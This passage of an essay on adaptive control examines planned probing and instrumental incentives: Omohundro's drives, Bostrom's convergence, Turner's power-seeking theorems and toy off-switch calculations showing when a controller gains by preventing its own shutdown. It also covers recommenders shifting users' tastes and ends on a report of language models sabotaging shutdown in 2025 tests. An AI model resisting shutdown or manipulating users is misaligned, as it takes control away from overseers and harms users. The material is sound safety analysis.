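Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea behind RL² to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model got three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. Success on the third attempt also counted towards the reward for the first, with a weight of 0.36, so early exploration could be rewarded. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's success rate was 11 percentage points higher on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 points higher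 on Minesweeper and 19 points higher in a simulated online shop. Ordinary training may even discourage exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the same model reached an average of 28.5% of the checkpoints when exploring without a task, but only 18.8% after training on tasks.

However, a system can improve with experience without learning from consequences. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave models their own earlier attempts at programming and science tasks, along with the scores. Qwen-3.5-9B improved almost as much when the scores were inverted, random or missing as when they were true. In a stricter programming test, six models received fixed sets of attempts, giving 360 model-problem pairs. The model did better with true scores than with either random or inverted ones in only 14 pairs. It improved regardless of the scores in another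 133, and didn't improve at all in the remaining 213.

Seeing earlier attempts mainly made the models more likely to repeat them. A system that improves equally when its failures are labelled as successes isn't adapting to the effects of its actions. However, Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models and, unlike Jiang and colleagues, didn't train them across attempts.

Other models find useful information and don't use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted solutions in the environments where models were working. In over 90% of attempts in one environment, models saw a description of a command that returns the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. Some of the models may instead have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating.

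*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) contains the closest equivalent of reversing the actuator. A model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and wins money if the answer is correct. Then, without warning, all the correct answers switch sides. A model that relearns each word separately will make a mistake on every one, while a model that infers the switch can reverse all its answers after one mistake, including those for words it hasn't yet seen since the switch.

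In some sessions the models did this. Almost all their answers were wrong on the first trial after a switch, and about 80% were right on the second, compared with over 90% for people. But Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for above-chance accuracy on the second trial, so the 80% overstates how well the models usually do. How often such sessions occur is more informative. They were less common among models than among people, and more common in larger models. In the other sessions, the models recovered slowly, which still counts as adaptation.

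Training on reversals doesn't guarantee recovery from them either. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including one in which the better of two options changed several times. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur had to make the choices itself, it responded only weakly to a single reversal, and in some runs not at all.

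### Holding parts fixed

An experimenter can find which part of a machine does the adapting by reversing the actuator repeatedly and holding a different part at its old value each time. In the simple tank controller, the stored number h does the adapting. If the experimenter resets h to 1 after every step with the valve reversed, the deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, and the controller never recovers. Resetting h does no harm when the valve works normally, so it removes the ability to adapt without damaging ordinary control.

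Freezing the gauge would also prevent recovery, but only by cutting off information. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart by copying h = −1 into a fresh controller, which then handles the reversed valve correctly from the first step. Copying an old gauge reading wouldn't have this effect.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) ran experiments like these on Disco103, a learning rule that a computer discovered. The rule has fixed weights and a changing memory, and it adjusts the weights of a separate agent. When Luo reversed the agent's observations and froze the rule's memory, the agent still recovered completely. The recovery must therefore have depended on something still changing, most likely the agent's own weights.

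In another experiment, Luo transplanted memories between learners whose rewards differed in size by a factor of a million. A learner with a mismatched memory scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 if Luo restored the original after every update. A memory from a learner with rewards of the same size worked well either way, scoring 0.90 and 0.93. So holding the memory fixed did harm only when its contents were wrong for the task.

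Old data can also hide where adaptation happens. After Luo reversed an agent's actions, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, an older algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. But matching the sizes of the two stores turned Disco103's lead of 0.516 into a deficit of 0.090, and emptying the store at the moment of the reversal increased the deficit to 0.315. DQN had apparently been slow because it was still learning from experience that no longer applied.

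*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) lists three places where adaptation can reside: the current context, a stored object outside the network, and the network's weights. The stored object can be very small. In *SpikeWorld* (2026), a robot's predictor and control policy stay frozen after a motor weakens, and only a small external store changes. *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (2026) reports that adjusting just 512 numbers restored much of the control lost when simulated bodies changed. If the agent's boundary excludes those numbers, nothing inside it adapts.

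For the six machines, the part to hold fixed when someone reverses the actuator would be:

| Machine | Part to hold fixed | When adaptation would otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The designers' plans | When they design a new model |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | The engineers' table | When they revise it |
| Relay auto-tuner | The direction set by the installer | When someone corrects it |
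| Self-tuning regulator | The stored estimate | Within a few sampling steps |
| Dual controller | The probability distribution over plants | Within a few sampling steps |
| Recurrent network trained on reversals | Its internal memory | Within the same episode |
| Recurrent network not trained on reversals | Its weights | When someone retrains it |

Testing one part at a time can fail if two parts can do the same job. For example, a language model might record a reversal both in its context and in a file of notes, and recover if it loses either one. The experimenter would have to hold both fixed to stop it from adapting. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) calls the frozen model "only one part of the system", because other software decides which memories and summaries reach it. After a reversal, that software can help the model adapt by supplying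 recent evidence, or prevent it from adapting by supplying outdated evidence.

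## How to tell planned probing from noise and instability

Holding parts of a machine fixed can show which part adapts, but not why the machine disturbed its plant. A dual controller probes because it calculates that the information will lower its later losses. Many other tuners also disturb their plants and learn from the results, but their disturbances come from a fixed signal, random noise or a fault. These disturbances can look very much like planned probing from the outside.

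### Oscillation that nobody wanted

The relay auto-tuner makes its plant oscillate on purpose, whereas an earlier Honeywell autopilot, which flew on the X-15, oscillated because its designers couldn't avoid it. The autopilot's relay applied full power one way or the other, depending on whether the aircraft's response was above or below that of a model. In a 1959 account quoted by Åström, H. Schuck of Honeywell explained that the engineers wanted a very high gain, which a relay provides, but that a relay also makes the loop oscillate, and "we don't want an oscillatory aircraft." So they looked for ways to keep the oscillation small.

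The oscillation was still useful because it let the relay adjust automatically to changes in the plant, without estimating anything. A relay's output is the same size however large the error is, so its effective gain falls as the oscillation grows. If the plant becomes five times as responsive, the oscillation becomes about five times as large, the relay's effective gain drops to about a fifth, and the loop's total gain stays roughly the same. In Åström's simulation, the relay adjusts to such a fivefold increase on a plant where an ordinary linear controller would become unstable if the gain more than doubled.

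### How a fixed dither finds a gradient

*Extremum seeking* is a method for finding a machine's best setting when that setting is unknown. *Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026) traces the method to a 1922 scheme by Maurice LeBlanc for electric railways, and compares it to a cook repeatedly adding a little salt to soup and tasting it. The controller adds a small, regular wobble, called a *dither*, to its setting and measures whether performance rises and falls with it.

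Suppose that a setting x has a cost h(x), which the controller can measure but has no formula for. The simplest version, as *Large Gain Stability of Extremum Seeking and Higher-Order Averaging Theory* (2013) gives it, is

dx/dt = −η h(x + a sin t) sin t,

where a is the size of the dither and η sets the speed of adjustment. For a small dither, the measured cost is about h(x) + a h′(x) sin t, where h′ is the slope of the cost. Multiplying by sin t gives two terms. The first, h(x) sin t, averages to zero over a cycle. The second, a h′(x) sin² t, averages to a h′(x)/2, because sin² t has an average of one half. On average, therefore,

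dx/dt = −(ηa/2) h′(x),

and the setting moves downhill.

For example, suppose the cost is (x − 3)² and the dither shifts x by 0.1 in each direction. At x = 5, the cost is 4.41 at the top of the dither and 3.61 at the bottom. The cost rises with the dither, so the controller lowers x. At x = 1, the cost is 3.61 at the top and 4.41 at the bottom, so the controller raises x. The designers only need to know whether they are looking for a minimum or a maximum.

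Oliveira writes that the controller "deliberately explores its environment". *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) is more guarded. It puts "learn" in quotation marks and notes that the only computation the method needs is adding and multiplying by the dither. The guarded description seems better, because the system's designer chooses the dither's shape, size and speed, as *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable* (2025) explains. After x reaches 3, the dither continues and adds an average of 0.005 to the cost for as long as the machine runs. This is sensible if the best setting might change, but the controller would do the same if the best setting could never change.

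### Bursting

Engineers who want accurate estimates often add noise to a self-tuning regulator's inputs to provide persistent excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that good control doesn't require this, since a regulator can bring its error to zero with the wrong parameters. But a regulator without enough excitation is vulnerable to *bursting*, in which it runs quietly for a long time, suddenly oscillates, and then settles again.

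They explain bursting with a simple plant that Anderson analysed in 1985. Take a tank whose level follows y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t), and a regulator that should hold the level at 1. Its control law is u = −θ₁y + θ₂, and it adjusts both parameters as it runs. The level then follows

y(t+1) = (1 − θ₁) y(t) + θ₂.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, an undisturbed level of 1 stays at 1, so the measurements are the same for the pair (1, 1) as for (2.1, 2.1). After a disturbance, the first pair removes the deviation in one step, while the second multiplies it by −1.1 at each step, so the deviation keeps changing sign and growing by a tenth.

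Small disturbances can slowly push the parameters from the first pair towards the second, and the data provide no correction. Once the parameters pass 2, the loop is unstable. At 2.1, a deviation of 0.01 would grow to about 0.1 in 24 steps. The swings in the level then make it possible to distinguish one pair from another, and the regulator moves its parameters back to values that work. The level settles, and the drift can start again.

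The instability caused the oscillation, and the information was a side effect, though an observer might think that the regulator had detected that its estimates were bad, run an experiment and stopped when they were good enough. The same burst could happen a minute before the plant shut down for good, when better estimates would be useless. So showing that a machine disturbs its plant when its estimates are bad and stops when they are good isn't enough to show that it planned the probing.

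### How well crude exploration works

On one standard problem, exploring by adding random noise works about as well as any method can. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) studied a linear plant with unknown parameters and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input. They measured a controller's *regret*, which is its total cost over T steps minus the cost of the best linear controller that could be chosen knowing the plant's parameters.

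Their controller uses certainty equivalence, adds random noise to its inputs, and updates its estimates at intervals that double each time. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so running it 100 times as long gives about 10 times the regret. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on √T in general. This disproved a conjecture that regret could grow only logarithmically.

A controller has to deviate from the best control law to tell some plants apart, as in Åström's example of parameters that feedback makes impossible to identify. This deviation worsens its control performance.

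The noise must also fade, because noise of constant variance adds about the same loss at every step, making the total loss grow in proportion to T. If the variance at step t is 1/√t instead, the variances add up to about 200 over 10,000 steps and about 2,000 over a million. A simple schedule can make noise fade this way, so exploration that fades as a controller learns is not a sign of planning either.

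The result concerns only how fast regret grows with T, so a planned strategy could still halve the regret at every T. Simchowitz and Foster also note that simple random exploration does badly on other problems. If a robot had to choose the correct one of two doors 20 times in a row to reach its goal, random choices would succeed about once in a million attempts. On linear plants, though, good performance is weak evidence that a controller plans its probes.

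### Controllers that probe when they are uncertain

In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, Rantzer (2025) derives a controller that uses randomness more selectively. It minimises the worst-case cost over all allowed plants and disturbances. In the one-dimensional case, the state x is multiplied by either α or −α at each step, and the input's effect on x may be positive or negative. The controller scores how strongly its past data favour the best-fitting plant.

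If the score is at least 2α²x², the controller treats that plant as the true one and adds no randomness. Below that threshold it randomises, so the randomness depends on the evidence rather than on a timetable. For example, if α and x are both 1, the certainty-equivalent input is either 1 or −1 and the threshold is 2. With a score of zero, the controller can toss a coin between the two inputs. With a score of 1, it can apply the certainty-equivalent input 75% of the time and the opposite input 25% of the time. The result covers only plants whose input matrix is known apart from its sign, and the cost includes no penalty for large inputs.

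In *Dual adaptive model predictive control*, Heirung, Ydstie and Foss test probing on a simulated plant whose output is a weighted sum of its last four inputs. The weights change from 2.5, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.9 to 4.2, 2.2, −0.2 and 0.6. Both sets add up to 6.8, so a constant input keeps the output at its reference of 5, and neither the dual controller nor a certainty-equivalent one detects the change.

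The researchers then reset the dual controller's uncertainty to a high value. It moved the output away from the reference for about five steps, learned the new weights and returned. When the reference later changed to −2, it moved there smoothly, while the certainty-equivalent controller went past the lower limit and oscillated. With a tenth as much initial uncertainty, the dual controller probed less and stopped sooner. Its uncertainty came from the reset, not from detecting that the weights had changed. Before the reset, it had no uncertainty about the old weights and behaved just like the certainty-equivalent controller.

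Other recent designs combine exploration with a task without quite planning for later benefits. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method first developed for robots that search for a source in an unknown environment. Its controller looks for the most economical cruising speed of an electric car. In simulation, extremum seeking came close to the best speed but kept oscillating around it, while the dual controller settled as its uncertainty fell. The dual controller needed at most 83 microseconds per input on a car's embedded processor, so approximate dual control can now require fairly little computation.

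This controller looks only one step ahead. It minimises the squared distance between the next speed and the predicted best speed, plus the uncertainty that will remain after the next measurement. That measurement can only help the controller choose later speeds, so the formula would reward exploration even if the drive were about to end, much as an explicit bonus for information would.

Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise such bonuses in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* because they can lead a robot to keep reducing its uncertainty after this has stopped helping the mission. Their planner, for quadrotors and racing cars, considers several informative manoeuvres and discards any that are unsafe or would exceed a budget for exploration. It then chooses the one that should reduce uncertainty most, or carries on without exploring if none remains. This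 limits how much exploration can harm the mission, but doesn't ensure that a manoeuvre within the budget is worthwhile.

### Changing what the information is worth

An experimenter can learn more by changing the value of the information and seeing whether the disturbance changes with it. The two-step example shows what to expect. Suppose the controller measures only once, at the first step, and then applies its best estimate at each of N later steps. Its expected total loss is

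u² + P + NP / (1 + Pu²),

which is smallest when

u² = (P√N − 1) / P,

or when u is zero if P√N is less than 1. With P = 4, the best first inputs are:

| Later steps, N | Best u² | Best first input | Expected total loss | Total loss without probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 or −0.87 | 5.75 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.32 or −1.32 | 7.75 | 20 |
| 9 | 2.75 | 1.66 or −1.66 | 9.75 | 40 |

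Planned probing should therefore vanish at the last step and grow with the number of steps remaining. It should also vanish when the later losses no longer depend on θ. If each later loss counts only a quarter as much, the best probe for N = 4 falls from 1.32 to 0.87. Positive and negative probes are equally good, so their average may be zero, and the experimenter should compare their squares instead.

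The square root in this formula also helps explain why crude noise does so well on linear plants. If the total squared disturbance is E, the remaining uncertainty is roughly 1/E, which adds about N/E to the loss over N steps. The disturbance itself adds about E, and the sum E + N/E is smallest when E is √N. A designer who gets the total about right may lose little by choosing the individual disturbances at random.

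The sources of disturbance differ in how they respond to these changes:

| Source of disturbance | One step left | More steps to go | Parameter stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay test | Runs if someone requests it | Same size | Same size |
| Extremum-seeking dither | Continues | Same size | Continues |
| Noise on a fixed timetable | Continues | Same size at any given step | Continues |
| Bursting | Can still happen | No systematic change | Can still happen |
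| Bonus for information, one step ahead | Continues | Same size | Continues |
| Dual controller with the correct horizon | Stops | Grows | Stops |

The last row requires the controller to have the correct horizon. Heirung and colleagues' objective rewards probing only if the plan covers at least two steps, but in their simulation the controller always plans eight steps ahead. If the plant were due to shut down after one more step and nobody shortened the plan, the controller might still probe. Rantzer's controller minimises a cost over an unlimited number of steps, so it has no last step. Probing just before a shutdown may therefore show only that the controller was planning past the shutdown.

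### Schedules that imitate a planner

A designer could write a program that simply applies the best first inputs from the table above: 0.87 with one later step, 1.32 with four, 1.66 with nine, and zero on the last step. It would pass the horizon test perfectly, although it would contain nothing about the value of information.

The experimenter can catch this program only by changing something its designer didn't foresee. For instance, a second sensor might measure θ directly after the first step, with a noise variance of 1, whatever the controller does. This extra reading makes a probe less useful, and the best value of u² falls by 1 wherever it was above 1. With four later steps, the best probe is now 0.87 instead of 1.32. With one later step, the best probe is zero and gives an expected total loss of 4.8, while the program with the copied schedule still applies 0.87 and has an expected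 loss of 5.25.

A dual controller would adjust correctly if somebody added the sensor to its model. But a designer who expected this test could instead write a rule for the sensor, and a long enough list of rules could pass any finite set of tests. The tests also don't show whether a machine calculates the value of information while it runs or uses a formula that engineers derived beforehand. They show only that its probing changes with that value under the conditions tested.

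This makes the choice of conditions especially important for a trained network, since nobody wrote its rules and its training may have covered many cases. If training included only runs with one and four later steps, a network that applies first inputs of 0.87 and 1.32 in those runs may just have memorised the two numbers. A first input of about 1.66 in its first run with nine later steps would be much better evidence that its probing depends on the value of the information.

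## When tuning produces instrumental behaviour

The calculation that makes a dual controller probe can also favour other ways of lowering its later losses. In the two-step example with P = 4, suppose a sensor with a quarter of the noise variance is available before the first step. Using it would reduce the best probe from 0.87 to 0.66 and the expected total loss from 5.75 to 4.94, so the controller should accept up to 0.81 of extra loss to get it. A certainty-equivalent controller would gain nothing from the sensor, because its first input is zero and the measurement therefore contains no information about θ, however accurate the sensor is.

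A better sensor is a resource, and this controller has an incentive to acquire it as a means to an end. Some alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to have similar incentives.

### The argument for instrumental goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from change, avoiding harm and acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates self-protection with a system whose goal is to play good chess. The system should try to stay on because it plays no chess when it is off.

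The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. He called this *instrumental convergence*. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and keep checking as long as doing so has no relevant downside.

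Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom also lists exceptions to common instrumental goals. Gathering information takes time and effort, and the information is worthless to an agent if it will never affect a decision. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A dual controller likewise stops probing on its last step, because what it learns can no longer affect a decision.

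The chess example leaves out a step. An ordinary chess program cannot play chess when it is off, but it chooses only among legal moves, and none of these affects the switch. The argument applies only if the system has an option that would keep it running and compares its options by how well they serve its goal.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where a *reward function* assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They ask what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

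Suppose a machine must settle permanently in one of three states, "off", A or B, and the rewards for these states are 1, 2 and 5 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. "Off" gets the 5 in only two of them, so the best policy avoids being off in the other four, or two thirds of the assignments. With a hundred alternatives to "off", each with a different reward, the best policy would avoid being off in 100 out of every 101 assignments.

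The proof relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and A makes A the best. Assignments that favour "off" therefore can't outnumber those that favour A, and other assignments favour B. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to environments with chance events and complicated routes between states. In Pac-Man, for instance, they show that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's real score.

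They define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in the "off" state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose where to stay can expect 2/3 if it has two options and 3/4 if it has three. But the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, while an action that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal for 2/3 of them.

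"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with every arrangement counted equally. But designers usually try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't make power-seeking optimal. The theorems also assume that the agent has some way to avoid shutdown. A thermostat can switch a furnace on or off, but neither action helps it avoid being unplugged.

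### Trained systems need not be optimal

A further objection is that real learned policies are rarely optimal, which Turner and colleagues also acknowledge. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker property. A decision rule is *retargetable* if changing a parameter can redirect it from one outcome to another. One rule they give as an example chooses A if a number is 1 and B if it is anything from 2 to 6. It optimises nothing, yet it chooses B for five of the six settings. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable. They show that retargetable rules tend to lead to the larger set of outcomes, and an agent usually has more outcomes open to it while running than after shutting down.

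This answers the objection about optimality, but it doesn't imply that every adjustable machine seeks power. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature, but no setting makes it seek or avoid being unplugged.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that first has the chance to avoid shutdown after its training is over. Many goals fit its training rewards equally well, including some that make shutdown attractive and some that don't. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting doesn't change its training rewards, but it can lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

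This works only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose shutting down brings a single reward of 5, while staying on brings a reward of 1 at every step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, staying on is worth 10 in total, so it is better than shutting down. If the multiplier is 0.5, staying on is worth only 2, so shutting down is better. The result also assumes that the agent has learned some goal, as *The Veto Variable* points out, so it can't show that training produces goals.

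The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that convergence is as strong as Bostrom suggests. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow finds that random desires would bias Sia towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but would not make Sia more likely than not to choose its own survival. *The Veto Variable* replies that if a particular goal requires a system to keep running, an early shutdown makes that goal harder to achieve, whatever random desires would lead a system to choose.

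Both points seem right. Gallow's objection matters when we know nothing about a system's goal, and the reply matters when we do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so instrumental convergence predicts little. It predicts more if the agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

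### Three conditions

With a controller, there is no need to average over possible goals, because engineers write down what it should minimise. We can ask whether that controller would seek a particular quantity, such as information, a resource or a higher chance of staying on. Three conditions seem to be enough to expect it, at least when seeking the quantity is worth the cost:

- The system's actions can affect the quantity.
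- The effect changes how well the system does on its objective.
- The system's planning, or the process that selects it, responds to that change.

When the quantity is information, the dual controller meets the third condition. The self-tuning regulator does not, because it chooses its inputs without considering what information they will produce, and neither does the relay auto-tuner, because it runs its test on request.

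The warehouse robot that recharges when its battery falls to 20% meets the first two conditions, because recharging helps it carry boxes. But it would drive to the dock even if it had no more boxes to carry that day. A robot that weighed the drawbacks of the trip against the value of the boxes it could still deliver would meet all three conditions by itself.

A system can meet all three conditions and still not find the right action, because it lacks the ability or hasn't had enough training. Conversely, a language model may write about resisting shutdown because its training data contain many stories about robots that do so, and it might write the same words even if staying on were no use to it.

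### A controller with an off-switch

Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that somebody will switch off the controller in the two-step example after its first step. Before that step, the controller can accept some extra loss to change this probability. Whether it should raise or lower the probability, and how much extra loss it should accept to do so, depends on what its objective counts after the controller is switched off.

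One possibility is that the plant runs on with an input of zero and its loss still counts. The expected loss at the second step is then 4 if the controller is off, whatever it has learned. With a first input of u, the expected total is

u² + 4 + ½ · 4 + ½ · 4 / (1 + 4u²).

The expected total loss is smallest when u is about 0.68. This probe is smaller than the usual 0.87 because the controller might be stopped before it can use the information. The expected total loss is then 7.16, compared with 5.75 if nobody can switch the controller off, so the controller should accept up to 1.41 of extra loss to prevent the stop.

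The objective might instead count losses only while the controller is running. The third term of the formula then disappears. The best first input is still 0.68, but the expected total loss falls to 5.16. If the stop were certain, the controller would have no reason to probe, so it would apply zero and lose only 4. It should therefore accept up to 1.16 of extra loss to make sure that somebody switches it off.

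The second result follows from an objective that counts only losses. Each extra step can only add to the total, so ending early can keep it lower. Suppose the engineers instead award the controller 10 points for each step it completes and subtract its losses. Without a switch, its inputs stay the same, because it gets the 20 points whatever it does. But if there is a switch, the controller should now accept up to 4.41 of extra loss to stay on.

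| What the objective counts | Result if the stop is impossible | If it has probability 0.5 | If it is certain | What the controller should pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's losses, even after a stop | Loss of 5.75 | Loss of 7.16 | Loss of 8 | Preventing the stop, up to 1.41 |
| Losses only while the controller runs | Loss of 5.75 | Loss of 5.16 | Loss of 4 | Ensuring the stop, up to 1.16 |
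| 10 points per completed step, minus losses | 14.25 points | 9.84 points | 6 points | Preventing the stop, up to 4.41 |

All three controllers plan equally well and face the same plant and the same switch, so planning ahead is not enough to make a controller protect itself. An engineer who tested them without a switch would see identical behaviour and could not tell which would try to stay on.

If the controller's model contains no action that affects the switch, the controller neither prevents the stop nor causes it. It still probes less, at 0.68, because its model includes the chance of a stop before it can use the information. The reduced probing is a response to the risk of a stop and doesn't change that risk.

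The controller can protect itself without a special action for doing so, though. Suppose an operator switches it off with probability 0.5 if its first input exceeds 0.5 in either direction, and otherwise leaves it on. If the plant's losses still count after a stop and the controller's model includes the operator's habit, its best first input is 0.5, the most it can probe without risking a stop. Its expected total loss is then 6.25. A controller whose model leaves out the operator's habit applies 0.87 and has an expected total loss of 7.25. To an outside observer, the first controller might simply look more cautious.

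What the controller learns also changes how much extra loss it should accept to stay on. Suppose the plant's losses still count after a stop, so that staying on is valuable only because of what the controller would do differently. Suppose also that the controller can decide whether to prevent the stop after its first measurement instead of before. If its estimate of θ is then 2, it plans to apply 2 where the stopped plant would get zero, so it should accept up to 2 of extra loss to stay on. If its estimate is zero, it would apply zero anyway, so staying on is worth nothing.

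The switch could even be worth keeping if the operator knows θ and stops the controller only when zero is a better input than the one it was about to apply. A stop can then only reduce the plant's losses, so the controller should accept some extra loss to keep the switch. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar qualification, accepting that an agent uncertain about its own objective may do better by deferring to people who can override it.

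### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

The third condition also covers systems that don't plan, if something else selects them for effects that they ignore. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how this can happen. They start with a recommendation system that is scored on predicting which articles users will click on. It can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its users' interests or driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data is *auto-induced distributional shift*.

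They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Of the three conditions above, the first two roughly amount to an incentive being present, and the third to its being revealed.

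One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains 0.5 reward immediately and loses 1 at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that counts only the immediate reward. It was therefore supposed to defect, and it almost always did.

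They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. This trains many learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still ignored future rewards. But large populations with frequent replacement often ended up cooperating. The outer loop copied learners that had cooperated earlier because they were getting higher rewards when it compared them.

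Another test had the same structure but no game. A learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would have no variance at the next step. Like a probe, a prediction just above 0.5 does worse now, adding about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but makes the next prediction easier. Without the outer loop, the learners stayed near zero. With the outer loop and a large population, they often predicted more than 0.5.

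A learner can also pick up such an incentive by accident. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, in the cooperation game with no outer loop. The learner again counted only the immediate reward, and it chose a random action a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which gives 0, with defecting after defecting, which gives −0.5. It therefore underestimated the gain from switching to defection. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a particular starting state and first memory, so the result shows that the accident is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

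Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours the cooperator. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacement after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning test, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

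### Recommenders and their users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top for one type of user, that type becomes more interested in similar articles. Users who like what they see also return more often. The researchers compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, using accuracy to decide which recommenders to copy, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

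With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the users changed faster too, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Better recommendations alone might change users more quickly, so it is more useful to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, recommenders with the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

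Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in this simulation. The copies of the environment soon contained different users, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. The results held only if the mix of users was roughly even at the start and changed faster than individual interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they programmed the recommendations to change users' interests. The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but not how large they are on a real platform.

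Krueger and colleagues cite several field studies of real platforms. In one, the range of items that a recommender offered to each user narrowed over time. In another, which covered 50,000 American internet users, greater reliance on social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. These findings bear on whether recommenders affect what people see and think, but they don't show whether a recommender changes its users because this improves its score. A recommender could narrow people's interests as a side effect of showing them what they already like.

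The length of a company's trials could determine whether tuning produces instrumental behaviour. Suppose a company compares two versions of a recommender. Version A gets 50 clicks per hundred articles every week. Version B promotes unfamiliar articles that users gradually come to like, and gets 40 clicks in the first week, then 50, 60 and 70. The company would keep A after a one-week trial but B after a four-week trial, because B averages 55 over the four weeks. Neither version plans anything, but the longer trial selects for changing users' tastes. Researchers could test whether this happens on a real platform by comparing recommenders that are equally accurate at first but come from trials of different lengths.

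### Tests on language models

Language models are harder to judge than controllers because nobody wrote down their objectives in full, and because they can imitate instrumental behaviour from their training data. In shutdown tests from 2025, models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on simple maths problems. But Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, point out that a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and details of the prompt.

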